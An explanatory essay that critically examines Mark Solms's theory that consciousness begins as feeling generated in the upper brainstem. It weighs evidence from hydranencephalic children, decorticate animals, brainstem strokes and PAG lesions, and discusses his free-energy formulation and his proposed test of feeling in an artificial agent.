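# Mark Solms's theory that consciousness begins as feeling in the brainstem

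## What Solms claims and whose work he builds on

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues that consciousness begins as feeling and that the upper brainstem, not the cerebral cortex, generates this feeling. He also trained as a psychoanalyst, and in the Nautilus interview *Consciousness Is Just a Feeling* he describes a career of trying to bring subjective experience back into brain science.

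Here, a creature is conscious if it has any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. It need not speak or reflect on itself. Affect is the technical word for feeling that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as hunger, pain, fear or pleasure. Most neuroscientists who study consciousness look for it in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, and their favorite example has been vision. Solms thinks vision was a bad choice, because a lot of seeing can happen without any experience.

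### The parts of the brain in question

The brainstem is the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. It consists, from bottom to top, of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. The hypothalamus and the thalamus lie above the midbrain. The hypothalamus monitors and regulates the state of the body, and the thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex. "Upper brainstem" is a loose term for the midbrain and nearby structures beneath the hemispheres. All vertebrates, including fish, have these structures.

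Solms's theory centers on a few small regions of the brainstem. The reticular activating system is a network of cell groups that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, count more than two dozen of these groups. Their cells release chemicals such as noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine over wide areas, which changes how strongly other neurons respond to their inputs. The periaqueductal gray, or PAG, is a sleeve of gray matter around the fluid channel that runs through the midbrain, and it is involved in pain, defense and emotional expression. The superior colliculi lie just above it, in the roof of the midbrain, and contain stacked maps of visual, auditory and bodily space.

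### Level and content

In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun published experiments on cats, which indicated that the core of the brainstem, rather than signals from the senses, keeps the cortex awake. Until then, most researchers had assumed that the cortex regulated sleep and waking, as it did the higher functions, and would fall asleep without sensory input. When Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated the core of the brainstem electrically, the slow, synchronized waves in the cat's brain recordings changed to the pattern of an alert animal. Disconnecting the cortex from this region brought the slow waves back, and destroying the region put the animal into a coma.

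In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) says researchers then rescued the old theory that the cortex is the seat of experience by dividing consciousness in two. They assigned its level, meaning how awake someone is, to the brainstem, and its content, meaning what the person experiences, to the cortex. Clinicians score the level on a 15-point scale. In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), he repeats the usual analogy that a television goes dark when someone unplugs it, even though the programs don't come from the socket.

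This is Solms's own account, and it makes the distinction seem more evasive than it needs to. The distinction is useful, since a person can be fully awake and see nothing after damage to the visual cortex. Solms disputes only the claim that wakefulness without a cortex would involve no experience.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper had already moved partly in this direction by 1954. Merker reconstructs their reasoning in the 2007 article *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. They had seen epilepsy patients stay conscious while surgeons removed large areas of cortex. They were especially interested in absence seizures, which involve little more than a lapse of consciousness. The person stares vacantly for a few seconds, does not respond, and then carries on with no memory of the gap. The abnormal discharge begins and ends in both hemispheres at the same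 time, which suggested a central source with equal connections to each. Penfield and Jasper never saw stimulation of the cortex produce the complete discharge pattern, but Jasper could evoke it in cats by stimulating the midline of the thalamus.

Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper concluded that a "centrencephalic" system in the upper brainstem completes the integration on which consciousness depends. The system is anatomically below the cortex but above it in the order of control. They defined the upper brainstem more broadly than Solms does, including part of the thalamus, and they denied that the system worked alone, because it normally employed the cortex. Solms goes further and says that the brainstem can support experience without a cortex.

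### Panksepp, Damasio and Merker

Solms takes the idea that basic emotions have their own circuits beneath the cortex from Jaak Panksepp, who founded affective neuroscience. Panksepp divided affects into bodily ones such as hunger and thirst, sensory ones such as pain and disgust, and emotional ones such as fear, rage, attachment and play. Each emotional system has its own chemistry and instinctive behavior, such as freezing or fleeing in fear, or crying and searching when separated from a caregiver. Panksepp also described a system called SEEKING, an urge to explore that depends on dopamine. Solms treats it as the default feeling of an animal with nothing more pressing to attend to. He interprets all these instincts as predictions that natural selection has built in, for instance that running away will end the danger. No such prediction fits every situation, and he holds that an animal feels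 the mismatch between the prediction and what happens.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in 1994 that feelings exist to register the state of the body on a scale of biological value, so that they are pleasant when the chances of survival and reproduction improve and unpleasant when those chances worsen. Solms describes his own contribution as working out how feeling relates to homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature or blood oxygen within the range it can survive. He does not think homeostasis alone is enough for feeling, because a thermostat feels nothing and people do not feel the routine regulation of their blood pressure.

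Bjorn Merker contributed the idea of a bottleneck in the control of behavior. No motor nerve originates above the midbrain, so whatever the hemispheres add to behavior has to pass through the narrow neck of tissue where the midbrain meets the region above it. There, a huge number of parallel processes must be reduced to one course of action at a time. Merker argues that three decisions are brought together at this point because each depends on the others: which need is most pressing, which target to go for, and what the body can do from its present position. A thirsty animal, for example, may do better with a muddy pool close by than with a clean one across open ground. Merker calls this arrangement the selection triangle.

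Solms adopts it under the name "decision triangle", with the PAG, the superior colliculi and the midbrain locomotor region as its corners, but he moves its center from the superior colliculus to the PAG. For Merker, the layered maps of the superior colliculus are the beginnings of a simulated world with the animal's own body inside it, and the animal is conscious because it occupies the viewpoint from which that world appears. Motivation arrives through the hypothalamus and the PAG and biases the simulation. In Solms's version, set out most compactly in *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021), all the body's needs converge on the PAG and compete there, and the colliculi contribute a map of current opportunities.

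The disagreement is about what consciousness is as well as where in the brain it arises. Merker defines consciousness as the medium of any experience, so a bare percept or a vague impulse to move counts as much as a feeling does. If that is right, an animal without a cortex might have a crude experience of the space around it, and there would be no reason to think that affect comes first. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) list Merker among the neuroscientists who share their view that affect is the most fundamental form of consciousness, but Merker does not claim this in the 2007 article.

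### The argument

Solms's case for putting affect first runs as follows.

1. Perception, learning and memory can all take place without experience.
2. A feeling cannot go unfelt, because a feeling that nobody felt would not be a feeling.
3. The upper brainstem generates feeling.
4. Consciousness in the cortex depends on arousal from the brainstem, while consciousness in the brainstem does not depend on the cortex.
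5. Affect is therefore the basic form of consciousness, and every other form rests on it.

Hardly anyone disputes that perception can be unconscious. A word shown on a screen for a few thousandths of a second can influence what people do even though they did not consciously see it. Cortical theorists also accept that the cortex needs the brainstem to stay awake. But this dependence proves little about where consciousness begins, since the cortex also depends on the heart.

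The premise that feelings cannot go unfelt is harder to assess. Solms accepts that the brain meets many needs without the person feeling them, and he uses the word "feeling" only when the person does feel them. Used that way, the premise is true, but it does not establish that any particular process in the brainstem is a feeling, and some researchers hold that the processes behind fearful behavior can run unconsciously. Solms insists that the point is not semantic, because the region that consciousness cannot do without is, he says, also the region that produces affect. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the upper brainstem generates feeling. As evidence, he cites the emotional reactions of children born without a cortex, the reports of patients during brainstem stimulation, brain scans of people in strong emotional states, and the action of psychiatric drugs.

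Solms's account of which structure generates consciousness has also shifted. In 2019 he held that the arousal processes behind ordinary wakefulness are themselves affective and make up the experiencing subject. Sal-Sarria and colleagues now write that arousal alone does not amount to experience; the reticular activating system keeps the brain alert, and the PAG gives that alertness its feeling. This proposal is clearer, but it weakens the evidence from coma. If arousal alone is not experience, then coma after damage to the reticular activating system shows only that experience requires alertness, which those who place consciousness in the cortex have always said. The case for a brainstem source therefore depends more on evidence about the PAG.

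The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey accepts that feeling comes first but rejects the brainstem as its source. According to Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, an announcement of a November 2026 debate between Humphrey and Solms, Humphrey ranks feeling above thinking but considers phenomenal experience a function of the cortex.

Solms describes the cortex's role as stabilizing consciousness rather than generating it. On his view, the cortex stores the images that perception and thought draw on, and it holds some of them steady in working memory while a problem remains open. This delay between an urge and an action makes thinking possible. The cortex also turns a bare feeling into a feeling about something, as when a hungry animal sees a particular fruit on a branch. Human beings have conscious sight and thought thanks to the cortex, but these become conscious only when brainstem arousal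 puts them to use in meeting some need. Once a solution becomes reliable, the brain turns it into habit and the experience fades.

### What feeling is for

An animal has many needs and cannot meet them all at once. If it is both hungry and tired, it cannot eat and sleep at the same time, so one need has to give way. A fixed order of priority would not work, because hunger may outweigh fatigue only up to a certain point, and that point depends on circumstances, such as whether there is food nearby or a safe place to lie down.

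Adding the needs together does not help either. If hunger and fatigue are both at 8 out of 10, a system that recorded only the total of 16 out of 20 could lower it by sleeping, and keep sleeping while it starved. The animal must keep the needs separate and satisfy each one. Solms thinks this is why feelings differ in quality. In his view, hunger feels different from fatigue because they are different categories of need, not different amounts of one thing.

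On Solms's account, feeling is useful when neither reflex nor habit covers the situation. In a predictable world, a long enough list of rules might settle every conflict between needs without it. His usual example is a person in a burning building who has never had to escape from one before. The sense of suffocation grows or eases as the person turns one way or another, and this guides the search for air. A tired and hungry animal entering unfamiliar country is in a milder version of the same position. It feels the need that wins the competition, and as it acts, it can change course depending on whether the feeling improves or worsens. Automatic routines handle the other needs. In another of Solms's examples, a lecturer may notice a full bladder only when the lecture ends and there is a chance to relieve it.

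### Free energy and precision

Solms worked out a mathematical version of this idea with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle. Friston starts from the idea that a living thing survives only while it stays within a small part of the range of states it could be in. A boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket, separates it from its surroundings. The organism senses and acts on its surroundings across this boundary and has no other access to them. It therefore has to infer the state of the world and of its own body, and to predict what its actions will do. Free energy is roughly a measure of how badly its predictions fit what it senses.

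For a single signal, the formulas in Solms come down to these:

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

Here F is free energy, and e is prediction error, the difference between what the system senses and what it predicted. The Greek letter ω (omega) is precision, the weight the system gives to the error signal according to how reliable it estimates the signal to be. "Log" is the natural logarithm, and dω/dt is the rate at which precision changes over time.

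In the term ωe², an error adds more to F the more weight it carries. With that term alone, F would be lowest at ω = 0, where the system ignores its errors. The term −log ω prevents this because it grows without limit as ω approaches zero. Precision moves toward the value that minimizes F and stops there, when 1/ω equals e², or ω = 1/e². With an error of 2, precision settles at 0.25, and with an error of 0.5 it settles at 4. From a starting precision of 1, the larger error gives a rate of ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so precision falls, and the smaller error gives ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so it rises.

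In the full model, ω also multiplies the effect of the error on action and perception, so changing it changes what the animal does and notices. Solms identifies this adjustment with the work of the reticular activating system, whose chemicals change how responsive cortical neurons are. He holds that affect is this same adjustment as the animal experiences it. Rising uncertainty about meeting a need feels unpleasant, and falling uncertainty feels pleasant.

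The formulas cover only part of the theory. They deal with one signal at a time and contain no term for weighing hunger against fatigue. Taken alone, they also give the wrong result for severe hunger, which should command attention, because they assign a large and persistent error a low weight, as they would an unreliable instrument. Solms addresses this in words rather than formulas, saying that the expectations governing bodily needs are part of the species' makeup and that experience cannot override them.

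The formulas also don't show why anyone should feel the process. A few lines of computer code can run them, and Solms agrees that much of the human nervous system sets its precisions automatically, without any experience. He answers that physiology and experience are two appearances of one process, as lightning and thunder are two appearances of an electrical discharge, a position philosophers call dual-aspect monism. He denies that the brain produces the mind in the way the liver produces bile. The process is a system's effort to stay in existence. Rising uncertainty about that effort is bad only for the system itself, so the badness exists only from its point of view. Each need also has its own quality, and only the winning need comes to the fore. Solms thinks these points together fully describe what a feeling is.

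That last step is open to doubt. A spreadsheet also keeps different categories, such as height and weight, in separate columns, but nobody thinks it experiences the difference. Being "qualitative" in the statistician's sense does not obviously imply having a felt quality. Solms concedes that an unconscious mechanism could conceivably have done the same job, but replies that animals could conceivably have moved about without legs, and that this is no reason to doubt that people walk on theirs. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a biological explanation rule out every alternative, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who asks what makes this particular function conscious.

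### From brainstem to machine

If feeling is this function, a brainstem need not be the only thing that can carry it out. Solms drew this conclusion himself in 2021, arguing that engineers could in principle build a conscious artificial system and that doing so would be the ultimate test of his theory. He also called for extreme caution.

In his most recent first-hand statement, from September 2026, Solms and colleagues describe an artificial agent that lives in a simple virtual world and must satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive". It has no direct access to its simulated body or surroundings. At each step it receives a limited set of signals, infers which need is most pressing and how to meet it, and acts while uncertain about both. They ask how anyone could tell if and when the agent feels, without claiming that it does, and they want other researchers to agree on the tests beforehand.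 In the interview with PRISM a year earlier, Solms expected an agent to pass some of the core tests within three to five years, and said that failure would mean his team had gone wrong somewhere.

One candidate test comes from animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, even though it does not feed them, and many scientists infer that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise keep returning to a place where misleading signals suggest that it is meeting a need. They do not consider this decisive, since a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings might do the same. Instead, they base their conclusion that such agents "may plausibly be said to feel something" on the mechanism inside the agent. But only someone who already accepts the theory has reason to take that mechanism as a sign of feeling, so the agent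 is a weaker test of the theory than Solms implies when he speaks of an ultimate test.

The current agent also differs from the one Solms has in mind because its needs are simulated. He told PRISM that a feeling machine must have actual needs of its own, such as keeping its power supply and avoiding damage to its parts. His team intends to put the design into a physical robot later.

Some neuroscientists who agree with much of Solms's account of feeling doubt that even a robot could be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Solms and his colleagues reply that Seth explains affect by principles, such as prediction and self-regulation, that do not depend on any particular material. They also say Seth allows that robots could have real, though non-biological, forms of homeostasis.

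Damasio doubts whether non-living materials could support feeling, and physiology gives that doubt some support. According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, Singer and Damasio contrast the fast, insulated and roughly digital signaling of the cortex with the slow, continuous signaling that carries information about the body's interior. In the slower system, many fibers have little or no insulation, chemicals spread through the fluid between cells, and neural and non-neural signals mix directly. A digital program can imitate the results of these processes, but it does not contain the chemistry. Whether that matters depends on whether the chemistry is part of what feeling is, or only how animals carry out a function that other materials could also perform.

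## Evidence from brains without a cortex

If the upper brainstem can generate feeling on its own, a creature with a working brainstem and no cortex should still feel. The closest human case is hydranencephaly, in which a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres and fluid fills the space. In *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024) attribute the condition to a blockage of both carotid arteries, probably late in the first trimester. The brainstem usually survives. Most affected fetuses die before birth, according to the case review *Hydranencephaly*, but some children who receive good care live for decades.

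Neurologists have usually classed people who survive without a cortex as vegetative, meaning they sleep and wake but are aware of nothing. The diagnosis sometimes seems to come from the theory that consciousness needs a cortex rather than from watching the patient. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly whose face showed joy when she heard music. Her diagnosis was still a persistent vegetative state, and according to the case report on her, there can be no consciousness without the cerebral hemispheres.

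### The children at home

In 1999 the pediatric neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with hydranencephaly whose caregivers had bonded with them and given them a fairly normal upbringing. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, credits Shewmon's team with the first account of such children in their own homes. Neurologists had predicted that all four would remain in a permanent vegetative state, but the team judged them conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination. The team reported that the children told toys apart and played with them, preferred some kinds of music to others, became anxious around strangers, and showed some sense that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

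Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes a girl whose scan shortly after birth showed almost no cortical tissue. A neurologist had compared her brain to a reptile's. When Shewmon first visited her, at age five, she smiled at friendly approaches and looked at objects that came close. She brightened at happy songs and often cried at sad ones. She enjoyed car rides, cried when the car stopped, and calmed down when it moved again. Shewmon believes the usual prognosis is self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone treats as a vegetable gets none of the stimulation that such behavior requires.

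To add to this small record, Merker began reading e-mails in an internet support group for caregivers in February 2003. He read more than 26,000 and saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, partly at Disney World, and filmed four hours of the children, who were between ten months and five years old. When familiar adults played with a child, they could take the child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children showed pleasure when they kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked a switch that turned on a favorite toy.

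The children's use of switches is stronger evidence than their smiles, since a child presumably has to learn that the movement produces the effect. But Merker had no comparison group, and he kept the 1,200 messages because they were revealing. His material shows what some of these children do on some occasions, but gives little indication of how many do so or how often.

Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, tried to fill that gap with a survey. Between March 2006 and May 2007 they collected answers from 108 primary caregivers, recruited through online forums used by some 200 families. Of the 408 questions, 106 related to consciousness, and about 90 people answered a typical one.

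| What the survey asked about the child | Caregivers who said yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Hears | 93% |
| Knows the caregiver and close family | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Tells family from strangers | 83% |
| Understands what people say | 38% |
| Sees | 31% (another 39% said "sometimes") |
| Makes choices | 27% |
| Says words and uses them meaningfully | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 9% |

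Aleman and Merker argue against the concern that parents might see more in their children than is there. They point out that 91% of caregivers said they had never seen the child turn toward a sore spot, although anyone inclined to exaggerate could easily have remembered one occasion. Three quarters said that the child did not give hugs or kisses. The caregivers also rated the children's hearing far above their vision, which matches the neurology of the condition, although few of them were likely to know why.

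This is good evidence that the caregivers did not say yes to everything flattering. It is weaker evidence that they were right about pain, because a caregiver can see whether a child touches a sore knee but not whether the child feels pain. Of the 85 people who explained how they knew, 70 mentioned crying or something like it. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the children cry when something would hurt, but the caregivers inferred the pain from the crying.

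The sample may also be unrepresentative, though Aleman and Merker see no reason to think so. People who join a support group and then volunteer for a 408-question survey are probably more attentive than most caregivers, and their children may be more responsive. Nobody examined the children for the survey or compared the answers with brain scans, and 29 of the children had already died. Aleman and Merker admit that the observations were informal, and they put real confidence only in the results for questions where one answer led by at least 50 percentage points. Even so, their portrait of a typical child includes responding to its own name, on which caregivers split only 66 to 34.

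Aleman and Merker put special weight on blank spells in children with hydranencephaly. Sixty percent of caregivers said that the child sometimes drifts off and stops responding, and most found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker argue that since the child was not asleep, it can only be returning to consciousness. They are assuming that the child is conscious when it responds, but a child who was responsive and never conscious would also seem to go away and come back. Recordings of brain activity could at least establish whether the spells are absence seizures, but Aleman and Merker knew of no physiological study of them.

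### The leftover cortex

Solms describes these children as born without a cortex, but most of them have some. Coppola points out that all four of Shewmon's did. Ing and colleagues think this undermines the main evidence for Solms's theory. By the time of the injury, a separate set of arteries is beginning to supply the back of the brain, so some of the occipital cortex, which normally handles vision, tends to survive. Ing and colleagues see no good reason why tissue that kept its blood supply should not work. They cite a positron emission tomography (PET) scan of a 16-year-old with the condition, which showed sugar uptake in the occipital and frontal lobes. They add that a fetal brain can reorganize after injury far more than an adult one, so even a modest amount of remaining cortex might be enough to support consciousness.

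Merker had already argued that the remnants of cortex may do very little. Under the microscope, some are scarred or malformed, and the fibers that should connect them to the thalamus are often missing. The PET scan suggests that this is not true of every patient. But the scan is of only one patient, and sugar uptake shows that tissue is alive and active but not what it contributes.

The main argument against attributing these abilities to leftover cortex is that the children hear well and see badly, even though visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly and auditory cortex hardly ever does. Aleman and Merker reason that leftover cortex would produce the opposite pattern. The brainstem would better explain what is observed, because its auditory pathway is intact and includes a midbrain structure that extracts pitch.

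Only half of this argument holds up. Aleman and Merker attribute the children's poor vision to damage to the optic nerve, while Ing and colleagues attribute it to damage farther along the optic pathways, in the parietal and temporal lobes. In both accounts, signals from the eyes fail to reach the visual cortex properly. Even a healthy visual cortex would be of little use for seeing if no signals reached it, so the children's poor sight is not evidence that their remaining cortex is inactive.

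Children with hydranencephaly almost never have auditory cortex, yet they recognize familiar voices, which suggests that the brainstem can do more with sound than relay it. Ing and colleagues offer no evidence that the fetal brain reroutes sound to surviving tissue elsewhere in hydranencephaly, though a defender of the cortex could suppose that it does. A more serious difficulty is that the argument concerns where the brain processes sound, not where it becomes conscious of it. The brainstem might distinguish the mother's voice from a stranger's even if the experience of hearing her depended on whatever cortex was left.

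Appealing to remnants of cortex also suits some cortical theories better than others. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network centered on the frontal cortex makes it widely available, and an isolated patch of occipital tissue seems poorly suited to do that. The appeal is easier to make for a theorist who thinks that activity within the sensory cortex is enough for consciousness.

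A few children seem to have had no cortex at all. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl who smiled as other infants do. After her death, microscopy showed no neural tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus did not function. Coppola describes a more recent case, a three-year-old girl in whom radiologists found no cortex. Clinicians reported that she recognized her mother's voice, laughed and cried, and played with her mother with some intention. Coppola received these reports partly as personal communications, and a scan can miss a thin remnant of cortex. There is therefore good evidence that a child can smile without a cortex, but much weaker evidence that a child who certainly has none can recognize her mother or play deliberately.

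### Animals without a cortex

Experimenters can remove an animal's cortex deliberately and check afterward how much they took. In 1928 Philip Bard described cats without a cortex that flew into a rage at mild provocation. Researchers called this "sham rage", which implied that there was no anger behind the display. In *Affect before diagnosis*, White (2026) concludes instead that the affect is real and the cortex no longer restrains it. The hissing and clawing would look the same in either case.

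According to Coppola, a cat still shows the full pattern of anger when surgeons remove everything in front of the hypothalamus, but not when they cut through the brainstem lower down. Organized rage thus seems to need the hypothalamus, which lies above all three corners of Solms's decision triangle. This supports a source of feeling in the upper brainstem, defined loosely enough to include the hypothalamus, better than it supports a source in the PAG.

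In the 1970s Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed nearly all of the forebrain above the thalamus in rats. The rats still learned to repeat simple movements that were rewarded with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. A fixed reflex could not produce this learning, because the rats changed their behavior in response to its consequences. Solms and Panksepp write in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* that researchers have long known that removing the neocortex spares emotion in animals. But learning from a reward does not by itself show that the reward feels good.

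Rats that lose only the cortex still groom, climb, swim, play, defend themselves and mate, and Merker notes that a casual observer would see nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage. White recounts a class exercise in which Panksepp had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had gone through a mock operation. Twelve students picked the wrong rat as the one without a cortex, mostly because the decorticate rat seemed more engaged and curious. Students who were guessing would do that badly only about 4% of the time, so the operation may have made the rats look livelier, though sixteen students are too few to be sure. The exercise shows how poorly people can judge from behavior whether an animal has a cortex, but it doesn't establish that the decorticate rats felt anything.

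Those rats lost their cortex at three days old, so the rest of their brains developed without one, as the children's did. Structures beneath the cortex might have taken on work that they would not normally do. If so, these cases would show that a brainstem can come to support feeling without a cortex, but not that it is the source of feeling in an ordinary adult.

Operations on adult animals partly answer this. Coppola finds that rats and cats have surprisingly similar deficits whether they lose the cortex at birth or in adulthood, although the early group does better at some things, such as caring for young. Animals operated on as adults still show fear, anger, curiosity and some learning, but in most reports they no longer show signs of joy. Reorganization therefore cannot explain all the abilities that remain without a cortex, but it may explain some of the positive emotion in animals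 that lost the cortex early.

There is very little evidence from primates. Johann Karplus and Alois Kreidl removed the hemispheres of monkeys in two operations and in 1914 described seven that lived for more than a day. One of them moved around its cage and made sounds like those of a healthy monkey, but its face was strikingly blank and it could not feed itself. Autopsies sometimes revealed small remnants of cortex in these monkeys too.

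### From behavior to experience

All this evidence is behavioral, and behavior can occur without experience. People with blindsight, for example, respond to things they say they cannot see. Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees, in a commentary published with Merker's article, point out that almost any organism with a central nervous system responds to its surroundings. They think the children could produce many of the reported behaviors reflexively or unconsciously, and they note that researchers usually rely on a spoken or manual report to establish that a perception is conscious. Anil Seth and the philosopher Matthias Michel also emphasize the distinction between behavior and experience.

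The usual reply is that people don't need a report to judge that a dog or a baby is in pain. They rely on the same crying and flinching seen in these children, and doctors depend on behavior when they assess a patient with brain damage. Shewmon and colleagues add that a scientist who saw an animal behave as these children do would readily credit it with basic consciousness. The philosophy blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* raises the possibility that the burden of proof then shifts to anyone who denies that the children are conscious.

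The comparison overlooks the fact that dogs and babies have a cortex. People attribute pain to a dog because of its behavior and because its brain is broadly like their own. Cortical theorists can therefore consistently accept the inference for a dog and reject it for a child with no cortex. But they cannot then cite the child as evidence that consciousness requires a cortex, because their only reason for calling the child unconscious is the theory.

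A useful test would look for behavior that healthy people manage only when they are conscious. Solms holds that feeling exists to settle conflicts between needs in unfamiliar situations, so settling such conflicts is one candidate. The observations of the children provide almost no evidence about this ability. Only 27% of caregivers said that the child could make choices, and severe motor disabilities may explain much of that low figure. Decorticate rats are less physically impaired, and Coppola reports that they learn simple associations but fail at more complex ones. An experiment that set a decorticate rat's hunger against its fear in an unfamiliar place would test Solms's theory more directly than further examples of rage or play.

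Doctors have to decide whether to give children without a cortex pain relief before such an experiment is done. Merker writes that parents often meet with surprise when they ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. The evidence is easily strong enough to justify the anesthetic, though it does not establish that the brainstem generates feeling.

### Before birth

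Newborns raise a similar question, because their cortex is present but immature. White argues that brainstem networks must produce a newborn's emotional expressions, since the cortex does not control movement until months after birth. This reasonably explains how a newborn cries, but the cortex receives signals well before it directs movement, so it may still contribute to what the newborn feels.

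Sal-Sarria and colleagues apply the argument to fetuses and conclude that feeling most likely first appears in the third trimester, from about week 28 of pregnancy. They report that serotonin-producing cells appear in the brainstem by about week 7, and that the fibers that carry noradrenaline are present by week 12. The PAG has receptors for opioids, serotonin and other signaling chemicals by week 19. Between weeks 23 and 28, fetuses stop reacting to a repeated vibration and react again when the stimulus changes. By week 28, they alternate between active and quiet sleep.

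The claim that a fetus with this anatomy feels something is an inference. It depends on the premise that the reticular activating system and the PAG are enough for feeling. Sal-Sarria and colleagues base that premise partly on the hydranencephalic children. They also count sleep-wake cycles and withdrawal from unpleasant stimuli as hallmarks of consciousness, but vegetative patients have sleep-wake cycles, and withdrawal can be a reflex. The evidence is weakest for the PAG, which is supposed to supply the feeling. They acknowledge that its role in the fetus is harder to observe and that its early connections remain largely unexplored.

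They treat myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, somewhat inconsistently. They dismiss its absence in the fetal cortex as largely irrelevant, arguing that the feeling system works mainly with fibers that have little or no myelin, yet they cite the brainstem's early myelin as a sign of its maturity. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether anyone can assess emotion, memory or volition in the womb.

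Even if consciousness begins in the third trimester, that timing does not favor the brainstem theory over cortical theories. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* puts the first connections between the thalamus and the cortex at around week 25, and many researchers consider these connections a foundation for consciousness. A cortical theorist could therefore accept the same date. Clear signs of feeling before those connections form would help distinguish the two views, but Sal-Sarria and colleagues consider the evidence from the earlier weeks too weak to support a firm claim.

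## Evidence from damage, stimulation and drugs

Adults with brain damage can often say what they feel, unlike children and animals without a cortex. Solms builds much of his case on the observation that a small amount of brainstem damage can end consciousness, whereas people can lose a great deal of cortex and remain conscious.

### Coma and the brainstem

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, mapped the damage in 47 people with brainstem strokes. Nine were in a coma, and in seven of them most of the damage was on both sides of the tegmentum, the central core of the brainstem. The damage was in the pons alone in four of the nine and in the upper pons and midbrain in the other five. Of the 38 people who did not fall into a coma, 29 had damage outside the tegmentum and nine had very small areas of damage on one side of it.

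Damage to the upper pons can therefore cause a coma even when the midbrain is intact. Four of these patients lost consciousness although the stroke had not reached the PAG, which lies in the midbrain. This doesn't contradict Solms's current view that feeling needs arousal as well as the PAG, but it means the coma cases provide very little evidence about the PAG.

The area where the coma-causing strokes overlapped most contains cells that release serotonin and noradrenaline, as well as the parabrachial nucleus, which receives signals about the internal state of the body. Four of the comatose patients developed a fever without any infection, and died. Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, argue that the same part of the brain regulates the body and arouses consciousness. The fevers fit that claim but support it only weakly, because many systems share this small area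 and one stroke can disable several unrelated ones.

Solms often says that consciousness is lost after damage to about two cubic millimeters of the reticular core, the size of a match head. In a debate transcribed in Mind Matters' *Consciousness* (2021), he says that "the lights go out" after such damage. In his précis of the same year, he writes that it "reliably obliterates" consciousness, and he credits a 2016 study by Fischer and colleagues, which compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. According to the review *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, the comatose patients were significantly more likely to have damage in one small area, in or near the medial part of the parabrachial nucleus.

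A comparison of this kind finds the spot where damage best separates the two groups, but each lesion may have extended well beyond that spot, so it does not show that anyone fell into a coma from damage that small. The nine patients in the earlier series who had very small damage on one side of the tegmentum and no coma are also evidence against "reliably". The review *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined injuries across the arousal network rather than to the loss of a single nucleus. Solms is still right on his underlying point that a fairly small stroke in the wrong part of the brainstem can cause a coma, while a stroke of the same size in the cortex generally does not.

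### Damage to the PAG

If the PAG gives wakefulness its feeling, destroying it should leave a creature awake but without feeling. Sal-Sarria and colleagues report that the outcome depends on how far the damage extends. Extensive damage to both sides of the PAG abolishes nearly all behavioral signs of consciousness in several species of mammal, as in Bailey and Davis's animal experiments, and in rare human cases from Schiff. When the damage is restricted to the PAG, emotional expression disappears but wakefulness remains, a result Motta and colleagues call an "affective blank stare".

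The extensive lesions are difficult to interpret because the PAG is closely connected to the reticular activating system and lies beside parts of it. A large lesion may simply have put the animal into something like a coma. *Different diseases, same circuits* (Toker and Monti, 2025) describes comas caused by fungal abscesses around the midbrain's fluid channel and attributes them to damage to arousal centers. *The Affective Core of the Self* states that lesions of the midline structures beneath the cortex cause coma and end all mental and intentional life. These structures include the PAG, but also the hypothalamus, part of the thalamus and the main sources of serotonin and noradrenaline, so the PAG's own contribution remains unclear.

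The restricted lesions are more useful, since the animal stays awake but visibly loses expression. Stimulating one part of the PAG makes an animal flee or cry out, and stimulating another part makes it freeze, which suggests that the PAG helps to turn emotion into behavior. An animal that stares blankly after losing this route might be terrified but unable to show it, or it might feel nothing. Neurologists face a similar problem with akinetic mutism, in which, according to Toker and Monti, people are conscious but do almost nothing on their own initiative. Sal-Sarria and colleagues equate the blank stare with "non-responsive wakefulness", a term close to the newer name for the vegetative state. Vegetative patients are by definition unaware, so using the term assumes that the animal is unaware too, which is the point in question.

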